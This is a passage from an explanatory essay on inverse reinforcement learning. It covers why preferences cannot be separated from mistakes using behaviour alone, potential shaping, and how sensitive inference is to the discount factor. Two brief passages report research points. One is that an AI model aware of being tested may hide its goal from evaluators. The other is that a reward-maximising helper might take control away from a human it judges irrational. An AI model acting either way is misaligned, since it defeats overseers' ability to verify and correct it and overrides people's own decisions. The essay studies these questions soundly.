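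IRL researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. First, doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which policy is best, but this is harmless because the agent's order of preference stays the same. Second, several quite different reward functions may explain the best behaviour in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching the agent behave optimally in enough other environments. This method doesn't work when the agent may be irrational, because a planner that ignores rewards can fit the agent's behaviour in every environment.

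A short proof in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) starts with two possible worlds that produce the same archive of observations but call for different actions. Any procedure based on the archive picks each action with the same probability in both worlds, and the probabilities of the two actions add up to at most 1. In at least one of the worlds, the procedure will therefore pick the wrong action at least half the time. A longer archive of the same kind doesn't reduce this minimum error rate.

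In practice, agents may also behave differently when someone is watching. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a limited number of tests may not reveal the goal of an AI model that can tell when it is being tested. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't depend on concealment, because their observer also knows what the agent does when nobody is looking.

### Five explanations of one rook move

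A chess player gives up a rook and checkmates the opponent ten moves later. An observer knows what this player would do in every possible position. The natural explanation is that the player wants to win and plans well, but Armstrong and Mindermann's method yields four other explanations that fit exactly the same moves.

In three of them, which they call degenerate, either the planner or the reward function contains nearly all the detail needed to determine the player's moves. The player may want nothing and follow a fixed rule that specifies these moves. Or the player may get a reward of 1 for the move they make in each position and 0 for any other, and always choose the highest immediate reward. The third reverses the signs, so the player gets −1 for that move and 0 for any other, but always chooses the lowest immediate reward. The fourth alternative reverses both signs in the natural explanation,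 so the player wants to lose and always picks the worst move for losing.

| What the player wants | How the player chooses | What giving up the rook was |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Plans well | A sacrifice |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Neither a sacrifice nor an error |
| To make exactly these moves | Takes the highest immediate reward | Neither, because it cost the player nothing |
| To avoid exactly these moves | Takes the lowest immediate reward | An error |
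| To lose | Picks the worst move for losing | An error |

All five explanations predict every move the player will ever make. If speech counts as behaviour, they also predict everything the player says. So a player who wants to lose and a player who wants to win would describe the same winning idea when asked about the rook.

The last two explanations fit the moves, and they are absurd as descriptions of a person only because of what the observer already believes about people. The observer may also have to choose between two believable explanations, as with the chess program that kept its bishops.

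### What a wrong guess can cost

The choice matters most when the observer wants to act on the agent's behalf. A helper's regret is the value of the best policy under the agent's true reward function, minus the value of the policy the helper follows. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied agents that receive false information about their rewards. Whatever policy π the helper follows, there is some reward function for which

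regret of π ≥ ½ × (the largest regret of any policy under any reward function)

Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each reward function with a mirror image, in which a reward of r becomes 1 − r. Over t steps, the helper's total rewards under the two functions add up to t, so a higher total under one means a lower total under the other. For the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst possible totals, the helper's regret under that function and its regret under the mirror image add up to the gap, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more.

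For example, suppose a helper takes over the chess player's next game and is strong enough to win or lose at will. The outcome the player wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. If the helper wins with probability q, its regret is 1 − q when the player wants to win and q when the player wants to lose. The helper can't guarantee a regret below ½, and it can guarantee ½ only by tossing a coin to decide whether to win or lose.

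This theorem covers only the worst case and treats every reward function as possible, however unlikely. A helper who is 99 per cent sure that the player wants to win should win, which gives an expected regret of 0.01. Everitt and colleagues don't find their result surprising, because they placed no limit on how false the information could be. One referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper said in a published review that applying the bound to preferences added little, since an unknown planner plays the same role as a corrupted reward.

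The bound also holds for a narrower range of possible goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that a helper can lose at least half of the attainable value when a reward function and its inverse are both possible. The player who wants to lose is therefore a more serious problem for a cautious helper than the player who wants nothing, because no move can disappoint a player who has no preferences.

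### Does the simplest explanation win?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor, and the theory that a player wants to lose but is perfectly bad at losing may seem needlessly complicated. They argue that the rule still can't separate mistakes from preferences.

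They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because a program that produces the pair can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three degenerate pairs. For the player who wants nothing, those lines define a planner that ignores its input and returns the policy.

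Suppose the policy takes 100,000 bits to describe and each of these conversions adds at most 50. Then no compatible pair can be shorter than 99,950 bits, and each degenerate pair needs at most 100,050. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most 100 bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

Reversing both signs also adds very little to a program's length. A simple chess program might assign 1 to a win and −1 to a loss, and look for the move with the highest value. The reversed program would assign −1 to a win and 1 to a loss, and look for the move with the lowest value. The two programs are about equally long, so an observer can't use simplicity to distinguish the player's goal from its opposite.

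Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results, but only for some programming languages. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the natural explanation and every other pair takes millions of characters. To exclude such languages, they require that the conversions add no more than some fixed number of bits. They rely on intuition for how small that number should be, and defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. They therefore describe their general claims about human behaviour as semi-formal.

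Penalising slow programs makes little difference. The greedy planner has to check every legal move against the policy, so with 30 legal moves it takes about 30 times as long, but that adds only about 5 bits under a measure that counts the logarithm of the running time. The planner that ignores rewards doesn't have this slowdown. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some positions and another in the rest.

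### Is the natural explanation longer?

An explanation that is only nearly the shortest can still be improbable, because the usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. An explanation 10 bits longer than another starts out about 1,000 times less likely. If the natural explanation were the shortest, an observer using this prior might safely dismiss the degenerate pairs, though perhaps not the explanation that the player wants to lose. The case against Occam's razor is therefore much stronger if the natural explanation is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and their supporting arguments are mostly qualitative.

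They mainly argue that the natural explanation contains a great deal of information about mistakes, because it determines how far each act falls short by the agent's own standard in every situation. In the degenerate explanations this shortfall is either always 0 or always 1, but for real people it is complicated. For example, Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to give its size for each person and product, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

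Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the policy doesn't contain all of this information, because people divide the same behaviour into goals and mistakes in different ways. In 1984, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different terms. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behaviour and haven't found one.

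The weak point is the comparison with the policy. Human goals and biases are no doubt complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program for the behaviour may already contain the goals and biases. A list of a chess engine's moves in every possible position would be astronomically long, but the shortest program for its policy is probably something like its source code, which includes both its goal and its method of search. The natural explanation of an engine may therefore be about as short as any other. The degenerate explanation, in which the engine has no goal, would be the same source code plus a line that sets the goal to empty.

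This would only partly rescue Occam's razor. A search for the shortest program might find the engine's code, but that code, like the bishop-keeping program, wouldn't show which of its values belong to the goal.

Nobody knows whether the shortest program for a person's behaviour would contain anything like a goal. The referee quoted earlier called it a strong assumption that information about biases remains complex even for someone who knows the policy, and noted that the constants in the proofs could be large. The referee found Armstrong and Mindermann's response convincing and raised the paper's score. A short rule for calculating people's mistakes from their behaviour would refute the conjecture.

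The argument doesn't count equally against Occam's razor in physics, though it may seem to, because physicists can test their laws by experiment. They divide the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws. Someone could instead propose a degenerate pair, in which the universe began empty and a single law lists everything that ever happens. Physicists use Occam's razor despite this possibility, and they can test a law by using it to predict what would happen in other circumstances. But an observer who knows an agent's whole policy already knows what the agent would do in other circumstances. The compatible pairs all imply the same behaviour and differ in what would be good for the agent, which no experiment on its behaviour can test.

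### Shared judgments and stronger priors

If the result applies to every observer, it applies to people, yet people often agree about one another's mistakes. When a chess player leaves a queen where a pawn can take it, spectators seldom wonder whether the player wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They hope that a few such assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from data.

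The theorem allows an observer to believe that the chess player is far more likely to want to win than to lose, and the observer may well be right. But that confidence comes entirely from the observer's prior. Watching more games can't add to it, just as watching more winters of cutting couldn't show whether the gardener had a false belief or wanted the view.

A stronger prior can also make behaviour informative again. If the observer considers only planners that tend to choose good moves, a player who keeps winning probably isn't trying to lose. The assumption doesn't need to be as strong as Boltzmann rationality. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that the agent improves, meaning that either its average regret shrinks towards zero or its policy approaches a Boltzmann-rational one. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward, and show that in other cases no guarantee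 is possible. Their assumption rules out an agent that becomes steadily worse at getting what it wants, a possibility that an observer couldn't rule out from behaviour alone.

What the observer counts as a mistake also affects what a helper should do. If the player's losing moves are errors, a helper that only wants to maximise the player's reward has a reason to take over the game. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the same reasoning would lead a robot to take control away from an irrational human. Their formalism can so far represent a person's interest in deciding for themselves only as part of the reward function.

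### Looking inside the agent

Two agents with the same policy may work quite differently inside, and an observer who can look inside them has evidence that the theorem doesn't cover.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She can pay to see his cards or give up the hand, and she pays. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold both tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob and think, from his confident play, that he does hold them. In that case she is losing on purpose to flatter him, which is a sacrifice if she also cares about the money.

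The paper gives a short program for each version of Alice. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and pays if it is above one half. The second estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and pays if it is below one half. Both programs pay in this hand, but anyone who reads the code can see which Alice wants the money.

This works only if the names in the code mean what they appear to mean, and neurons aren't labeled this way. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of the human brain would help an observer who had no rule for identifying beliefs, preferences and biases in it.

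In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of access to an agent. With black-box access, the observer knows only how the agent responds to each input. White-box access also shows the agent's parts and their connections. With structured white-box access, the observer also knows which parts hold beliefs, which hold preferences and which select actions. Armstrong argues that simplicity is a good guide for inferring the parts from behaviour, but not for labelling them. An observer might swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the parts or their connections. An observer could also count almost the whole agent as the part that selects actions, which is much the same as the planner that ignores rewards. Simplicity tends to favour this labelling because it has fewer boundaries to describe.

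Further assumptions can exclude such labellings. One is that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs when the agent observes something new. For people, Armstrong would add everyday judgments, for example that red faces and shouting are signs of anger. He hopes a few such assumptions would be enough to divide a brain into sensible parts, but admits that beliefs, preferences and biases may be too entangled to separate, even with many examples.

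One reader of the essay asked what would happen if preferences were only a way for onlookers to interpret the machine, and no part of it corresponded to them. Another thought Armstrong underestimated how much simplicity could help. When two hockey teams change ends for the second period, separating what each team wants from how it plays makes what happens next much easier to describe. A program that looks for short descriptions might therefore discover goals by itself. Armstrong replied that this might be so and was worth investigating empirically.

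### Charity as a condition of interpretation

Philosophers were working on a similar problem long before IRL. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers contrasts this with Donald Davidson's version, in which the interpreter starts from behaviour. Chalmers adds a third version, in which researchers start from the computations inside an AI system.

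Lewis's interpreter relies on several principles. Under the principle of charity, which Davidson also used, the interpreter should represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, by the interpreter's own standards. In Davidson's words, the aim is to find him "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Under Lewis's rationalization principle, the beliefs and desires attributed to Karl should also give him good reasons for what he does.

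The two principles rule out different explanations of the rook move. The rationalization principle rules out a player who wants nothing, who has no reason to give up the rook, and a player who wants to lose, who has a reason to keep it. A player who wants to make exactly these moves has a good reason for each one, but charity rules out this explanation because hardly anyone could share a separate desire for every move in every possible position.

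A charitable interpreter can still attribute mistakes. Lewis thinks the interpreter should attribute to Karl the errors the interpreter would have made with the same evidence and training. If a chess player gives up a rook because a popular book wrongly recommends it, a charitable interpreter will attribute the move to a false belief rather than a wish to lose.

Slips are harder to accommodate, because the rationalization principle has the interpreter look for a reason behind every act. Lewis requires beliefs and desires to fit his principles only for the most part, but doesn't say how many exceptions to allow. An observer choosing a value of β faces much the same question. In a 1983 postscript, Lewis conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically, since Karl is not the only one of his kind. Comparing Karl with other people might help an interpreter recognise the exceptions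 in Karl's case.

For Lewis, the principles are part of what it means to have beliefs and desires. A theory that violated them badly enough wouldn't count as a theory of what Karl wants. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept this, because they claim only that the extra assumptions don't come from observation. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. Even if the assumptions come from the meaning of "want", a programmer still has to supply them.

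Charity also depends on the interpreter. Lewis anticipates the complaint that the interpreter's standards are only an opinion, and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" But Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that three charitable people with different desires and evidence would interpret the same person in three different ways. They also argue that decision theory, which Lewis and Davidson both used to make the principles precise, doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves more than one interpretation open, fails to apply to ordinary people, or requires information that the interpreter can't have. For example, one theorem derives an agent's beliefs and desires from its preferences. But a preference for tea over coffee is already a state of mind, which the interpreter must infer from Karl's movements alone.

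Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what a person wants. On their reading, Daniel Dennett thinks that observers project beliefs and desires onto a physical system when they take the "intentional stance", treating it as a rational agent to predict what it will do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a doctrine of indeterminacy, according to which there is never a single correct way to settle what a person means and believes. If the same is true of desires, there may be no fact about whether some losses were sacrifices or errors. An observer who only wants to predict the chess player's moves can then use whichever explanation is most convenient, but a helper about to play the next game for the player still has to decide whether to try to win.

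## Can an observer tell a long-run investment from a liking for the act itself?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies when the observer doesn't know the planner, which is how the agent turns rewards into actions. But even an observer who knows the planner exactly may be unable to tell whether the agent is accepting a loss now for a gain later or likes what it is doing.

Suppose an amateur singer can spend the evening at home or at a choir rehearsal, and everyone who rehearses sings in a concert the next day. Staying at home is worth 0. The singer finds rehearsals tedious, so rehearsing is worth −3, but the concert is worth 5. The discount factor is 1, so the concert counts in full. Rehearsing is therefore a sacrifice, worth −3 + 5 = 2 in total.

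Another singer enjoys rehearsals, which are worth 2, and doesn't care about the concert, which is worth 0, so the total is again 2. If both singers are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, each goes to the rehearsal 88 per cent of the time, but the one who enjoys rehearsals gives up nothing by going. The observer of the 99 dull days may stop watching too soon, but an observer of the choir sees every concert and still can't tell the two singers apart.

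### Paying the reward in advance

The two singers' reward functions differ by what researchers call potential shaping. A potential, Φ, assigns a number to every state. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, shaping changes the reward like this:

R₂(s,a,s′) = R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let R₁ be the reward function of the singer who finds rehearsals tedious. Suppose the state of having rehearsed has a potential of 5 and every other state has a potential of 0. The rehearsal then earns −3 + 5 − 0 = 2 and the concert earns 5 + 0 − 5 = 0, the same rewards as for the singer who enjoys rehearsals.

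Potential-based shaping adds γ times a state's potential to the agent's reward when it enters the state, and subtracts the full potential when it leaves. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted by one more factor of γ and the two cancel. Only the subtraction of the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does. Shaping therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

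The potential can be any number. With −5 instead of 5, the rehearsal would be worth −8 and the concert 10, which makes the sacrifice much larger. An observer can infer from the singer's behaviour that the two rewards add up to 2, but not how large the sacrifice is, or whether there is one.

### Cancelling the concert

An obvious test is to remove the later payoff. Suppose the choir keeps rehearsing but cancels its concerts.

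| | Rehearsal | Concert | Going home with no concert | Total with a concert | Total without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment (R₁) | −3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Simple enjoyment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Exact shaped version (R₂) | 2 | 0 | −5 | 2 | −3 |

The investing singer now stops going, and the singer who simply enjoys rehearsals continues. But the shaping formula also applies to the new path, where it gives 0 + 0 − 5 = −5. R₂ describes someone who enjoys rehearsing but feels bitterly disappointed when no concert follows, so that singer stops going too. An observer who sees the singer stop can rule out simple enjoyment but still doesn't know whether the earlier rehearsals were a sacrifice.

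In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of three operations: potential shaping, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. An outcome that never happens doesn't affect the expected reward, so its reward can be anything. As long as the choir never cancels, going home without a concert could be worth 0, −5 or a million. Cancelling the concert tests that number, but it can't distinguish R₁ from R₂, because they differ only by shaping and so rank policies in the same order in every environment with the same discount factor.

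Many models exclude R₂ by assuming that a reward depends only on the current state and action, so the rehearsal must be worth the same whether or not a concert follows. If the singer goes 88 per cent of the time when there is a concert and 5 per cent when there isn't, the totals are 2 and −3, so the rehearsal is worth −3 and the concert 5. Rawat and Rust cite a general theorem of this kind by Cao and colleagues. If the observer knows the discount factor and sees the agent in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities, the agent's choices determine its rewards up to a constant added to all of them.

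A modeller can easily bring the ambiguity back by adding a separate state for an evening after a cancelled concert. If that state is worth −5, the rehearsal can be worth 2 again without changing any of the singer's choices. The two seasons then don't differ enough for the theorem to apply.

### What economists can recover

Economists study the same problem with dynamic discrete choice models, in which people repeatedly choose among a few options and each choice affects what they face later. One of the best-known, Rust's 1987 model, is about when to replace a bus engine.

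An analyst can infer differences in action value from choice probabilities. The singer rehearses with probability 0.88 and stays at home with probability 0.12, so rehearsing is worth about 2 more than staying at home, the natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12, when the value of the concert is included. Kang sets out Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 result that, if the analyst knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, two reward functions produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by potential shaping. More data from the same environment can't distinguish between such reward functions.

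An analyst can even explain any record of noisy choices without assuming that the agent is investing in anything. Rawat and Rust point out that the reward log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability with which the agent chooses each action, always fits perfectly. For the singer, this reward is −0.13 for going to the rehearsal and −2.13 for staying at home, and every later state is worth 0. The potential that produces this reward is the value of each state, so the agent is rewarded immediately for everything it expects to gain later. An analyst who adopted this reward function would never classify anyone's behaviour as a sacrifice.

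Economists often choose among the possibilities by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state, called the anchor action. This fixes the one number per state that potential shaping leaves open. Going to the rehearsal is worth 2 in total. If an analyst sets the concert at 5 and staying at home at 0, the rehearsal itself must be worth 2 − 5 = −3. An analyst who sets the concert at 0 will conclude that the rehearsal itself is worth 2.

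Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because the model can still represent any pattern of choices. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives the wrong rewards while the model still fits perfectly. Both are right, but the warning matters more when looking for sacrifices, because the choice of anchor determines whether an act looks like one. In the bus model, the anchor is replacing the engine, and a company can look up what that costs, but an observer can't look up what a concert is worth to a singer.

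Some machine-learning researchers try to learn the division between present and future reward from the data. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, fits one function for the reward and another for the potential. Kang shows that this recovers the reward only under demanding conditions: the reward must depend on the state alone, each action must have only one possible outcome in a given state, the states must be connected in a suitable way, and training must reach an exact optimum. The choir example fails the condition on connections because a rehearsal always leads to a concert, so moving a reward of 5 from the concert to the rehearsal doesn't change what the singer does.

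Some predictions don't depend on this division, though a prediction of what the singer would do if the concerts were cancelled does. If the choir pays its singers something worth 1 for each rehearsal and keeps its concerts, the total rises to 3 under all three reward functions in the table, and the singer goes 95 per cent of the time. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that important classes of predictions are likewise unaffected even when the data don't determine the rewards.

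### Patience or taste?

So far, the observer has known the discount factor. Suppose now that the observer doesn't know it, and that there are two singers who both value the concert at 5. One is patient (γ = 0.9) and finds rehearsals tedious (−3). The other is short-sighted (γ = 0.2) and mildly enjoys them (0.5). Rehearsing is worth −3 + 4.5 = 1.5 to the patient singer and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 to the short-sighted one, so each goes 82 per cent of the time, although only the patient singer is making a sacrifice.

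To separate patience from taste, economists look for something that changes the later payoff but not the immediate one. If two rehearsals are equally tedious but one leads to a concert worth 5 more, that rehearsal is worth 4.5 more to the patient singer and only 1 more to the short-sighted one. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a study of a programme that mainly subsidised firms' future production instead of their upfront investment. Firms that invested in response must have cared about the future. The survey notes that such studies also assume a mathematical form for the payoffs, so it is unclear how much of the estimate comes from the subsidy and how much from that assumption.

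Even a valid comparison may leave more than one possible discount factor. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) proves that each comparison of this kind narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values. Suppose that one choir gives its singers a party worth 3 the day after each rehearsal and charges them a fee that costs 3 the day after that. Compared with a choir that does neither, this adds 3γ − 3γ² to the value of rehearsing, which is 0.63 whether γ is 0.3 or 0.7. The less patient singer doesn't care much about either event, while the more patient one cares about both, but the party and the fee largely cancel out.

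Two numbers, present bias and the ordinary discount factor, describe the patience of a present-biased person such as the one with the parking fine. One comparison can't identify both, so *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses two. Choices in the second period show how much the agent cares about the third, but this depends on the two numbers multiplied together. A comparison using choices in the first period provides the second equation needed to separate them.

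### Several people with the same tastes

An observer can also compare people who want the same things but differ in patience. Suppose that two singers, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.2, both value the rehearsal at −3 and the concert at 5. Rehearsing is worth 1.5 overall to the patient singer and −2 to the impatient one. An observer who knows both discount factors can solve two equations for the two unknowns, −3 and 5. But if the observer mixes up the discount factors, the same equations give 2.5 for the rehearsal and −5 for the concert, so the singer who keeps going to rehearsals seems to enjoy them and dislike performing.

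Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, studied the case where the discount factors are unknown. They simulated experts who shared a reward function in three small domains. In one, the experts chose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. The researchers tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three experts, only the true combination allowed any reward function to explain everyone's behaviour. With two experts in the simplest domain, every combination allowed at least one reward function to explain their behaviour, and about 40 per cent of these functions generalised badly to new tasks.

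Observing a third singer wouldn't help in the choir example, because it would add one measurement but also one unknown, that singer's discount factor. When each expert makes choices in many states, each still adds only one discount factor, so the measurements can outnumber the unknowns.

The evidence from Yao and colleagues comes from a search in three small domains, so Rawat and Rust go too far when they summarise the study as showing that an observer can identify both the rewards and the discount factors from experts with different horizons. One of the study's two algorithms ranked the experts correctly by patience but did not recover their exact discount factors. Both algorithms also assume that the experts have the same tastes. If one singer goes to more rehearsals than another because they like rehearsing, an algorithm of this kind has to attribute the difference to patience.

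The discount factor that predicts best may not be the agent's own. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that when there are few demonstrations, assuming a shorter horizon than the expert's real one often leads to better imitation. A longer horizon makes more policies possible, and with little data it is easy to pick a wrong one that happens to fit. Too short a horizon also causes errors, so something in between tends to work best. They measured how well the resulting policy performed by the expert's true standard, not whether the inferred rewards were correct. An observer who assumed that the most useful horizon was the agent's own could mistake a patient agent for a short-sighted one, and its investments for things it enjoys.

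### A slightly wrong discount factor

Researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that any error in it can make the inferred reward function favour different policies from the true one. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proves that even a small error can lead to dissimilar policies, which they had earlier thought unlikely.

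This result uses a measure of distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rankings have almost nothing to do with each other. The theorem has three main conditions:

- Potential shaping doesn't affect the behaviour that the observer's model predicts. This is true of perfect and Boltzmann-rational planners, and probably of any model with ordinary exponential discounting.
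- In at least one state, the agent's choice of action makes a difference to what happens next.
- The observer allows for every possible reward function.

Under these conditions, if the observer assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the agent's, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 away from the true one.

The singer example shows why. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of −3 for the rehearsal and 5 for the concert, rehearsing is worth −3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5. An observer who assumes γ = 0.91 will accept any two rewards for which the rehearsal plus 0.91 times the concert equals 1.5. One such pair is −3.05 and 5, which is close to the true rewards. Another is −908.5 and 1,000. A singer with those rewards and a discount factor of 0.9 would value rehearsing at −908.5 + 900 = −8.5, and would stay at home. The observer's discount factor is off by only 0.01, but multiplying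 that error by a concert reward of 1,000 changes the value of rehearsing by 10.

A mistake about what an act leads to can do the same damage. If the observer believes the choir never cancels a concert, a reward of −1,000 for a cancellation fits the singer's behaviour perfectly. But if the choir in fact cancels one concert in 100, that reward lowers the value of rehearsing by about 10. Skalse and Abate prove that a single wrong transition probability is enough to remove the guarantee, provided the observer's model depends only on an action's expected reward.

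The Boltzmann model is more robust to some errors about the planner. According to the 2022 paper, it still identifies the best policies if the agent takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. The observer can recover the full ranking of policies, even with the wrong β, but only if the agent is Boltzmann-rational.

Small errors in measuring behaviour can matter too. With γ = 1 and a rehearsal worth −3, a singer who values the concert at 3.01 goes 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who values it at 2.99 goes 49.75 per cent. Only the first should go, but an observer would need thousands of evenings to tell them apart. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, even if the observer considers only reward functions of a fixed overall size.

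More data makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct a wrong model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that when rewards are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, even if the model is wrong. But this error is measured from the best-fitting weights, which may not be the agent's own. With enough data, an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can therefore get a very precise estimate of a sacrifice the agent never made.

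### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Skalse and Abate's theorems show that an observer needs further assumptions to guarantee a good answer, but not that bad answers are common. A single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if nearly all the others are harmless. In the choir example, the bad answer requires a concert worth 1,000 and a rehearsal almost as unpleasant as the concert is good. An observer who expects singers to have moderate tastes would never choose that answer.

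The later paper describes how to replace the worst case with a probability. Suppose the true reward function has a 95 per cent chance of belonging to a set of plausible ones, and the observer chooses from this set whenever one of its members fits. If the observer's model is reliable for every function in the set, the answer will be good at least 95 per cent of the time.

Some restrictions on the set of possible reward functions solve the problem only by leaving out the cases of interest. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount factor may do no harm if only one step in the environment carries reward. But an agent with such a reward function could never make a sacrifice, because it would have no reward to give up along the way.

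An observer can also make a large error when the agent's tastes are moderate. The patient gardener with the old lilac had ordinary tastes, but an observer who assumed a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9 still got them wrong. An error of that size in the discount factor is plausible, since published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely.

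## What further evidence can separate sacrifice from error?

An observer who can't tell sacrifice from error using a record of choices can watch what the agent does next, tell it something it may not know, time its decisions or ask it to think aloud. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, so each kind of evidence needs an assumption about how it relates to the agent's goals and beliefs. These assumptions are often easier to defend than a guess about the goal itself.

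### What the agent does next

An agent that accepts a loss for a later gain should be ready to collect the gain, as Morphy was with his checkmate. The clerk who left the office to earn more as a carpenter should look for carpentry work when the training year ends.

Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the clerk resigned for the higher pay, resigned for love of woodwork, or misread the offer and thought the training was paid. A clerk who wanted the pay or the woodwork would take a carpentry job 90 per cent of the time, and one who misread the offer only 30 per cent. If the clerk takes the job, the probability of a misreading falls from 33 per cent to 14 per cent. The probabilities of higher pay and love of woodwork each rise to 43 per cent, so the observer still can't tell whether the unpaid year was a sacrifice.

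The evidence is weaker if people make the best of their mistakes. A clerk who misread the offer is still a trained carpenter by the end of the year, and the old job may no longer be available. If that clerk has an 80 per cent chance of taking carpentry work, seeing the clerk take it lowers the probability of a misreading only to 31 per cent.

Preparations can be better evidence, because the agent makes them before it knows the outcome. A clerk who saved a year's rent before resigning evidently expected to go without a salary. If the clerk also asked several carpenters what they earned, the clerk probably cared about pay.

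An agent that undoes an act at once probably made a mistake. A clerk who learns on the first day of the course that there is no pay, and asks for the old job back, didn't knowingly give up the salary. But an agent can also have good reason to abandon a sound plan. The clerk might leave in the sixth month because the carpentry trade has collapsed. (Many costly acts can't be undone anyway. Nobody can put the flowers back on a lilac.)

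Economists sometimes test for inconsistency by letting people choose in advance and revise the choice later. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, prove that such revisions are very weak evidence of inconsistency if people may learn something in between. Their main result concerns single-peaked preferences, where people like an option less the further it lies from their favourite. The revisions then rule out a consistent person only if, for some pair of options, the later ranking always reverses the earlier one. If 70 of 100 clerks enrol in January and withdraw in September, news over the summer could explain all 70 withdrawals.

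### Telling the agent the truth

A person acting on a false belief can repeat the same mistake indefinitely and still correct it when told the facts. The gardener with the healthy lilac has now cut it for two winters. The three hypotheses were W (the gardener wants flowers and knows the facts), F (the gardener wants flowers but thinks cutting produces more of them) and X (the gardener wants the view). The observer now explains that lilacs form their buds the summer before they bloom. A gardener who wants flowers, and who understands and believes this, will value the cut at −3 and make it with probability 0.047, while one who wants the view will still make it with probability 0.731.

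| | W | F | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the explanation | 5% | 68% | 27% |
| If the gardener cuts the bush again | 1% | 14% | 85% |
| If the gardener leaves it alone | 7% | 84% | 9% |

These figures depend on the gardener accepting the explanation, which is a serious qualification because gardeners hear a lot of contradictory advice. If a gardener with the false belief has an even chance of ignoring the explanation, another cut raises X only to 43 per cent.

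The observer also has to correct the mistake the agent actually made. A gardener who knows that a cut costs this spring's flowers, but wrongly expects more in later years, learns nothing new from hearing that it removes this spring's buds, and goes on cutting. The observer can therefore give the facts one at a time. A gardener who overlooked the loss will stop on hearing about this spring's buds, while one who accepted it for the sake of later flowers will stop only on hearing that those flowers won't come.

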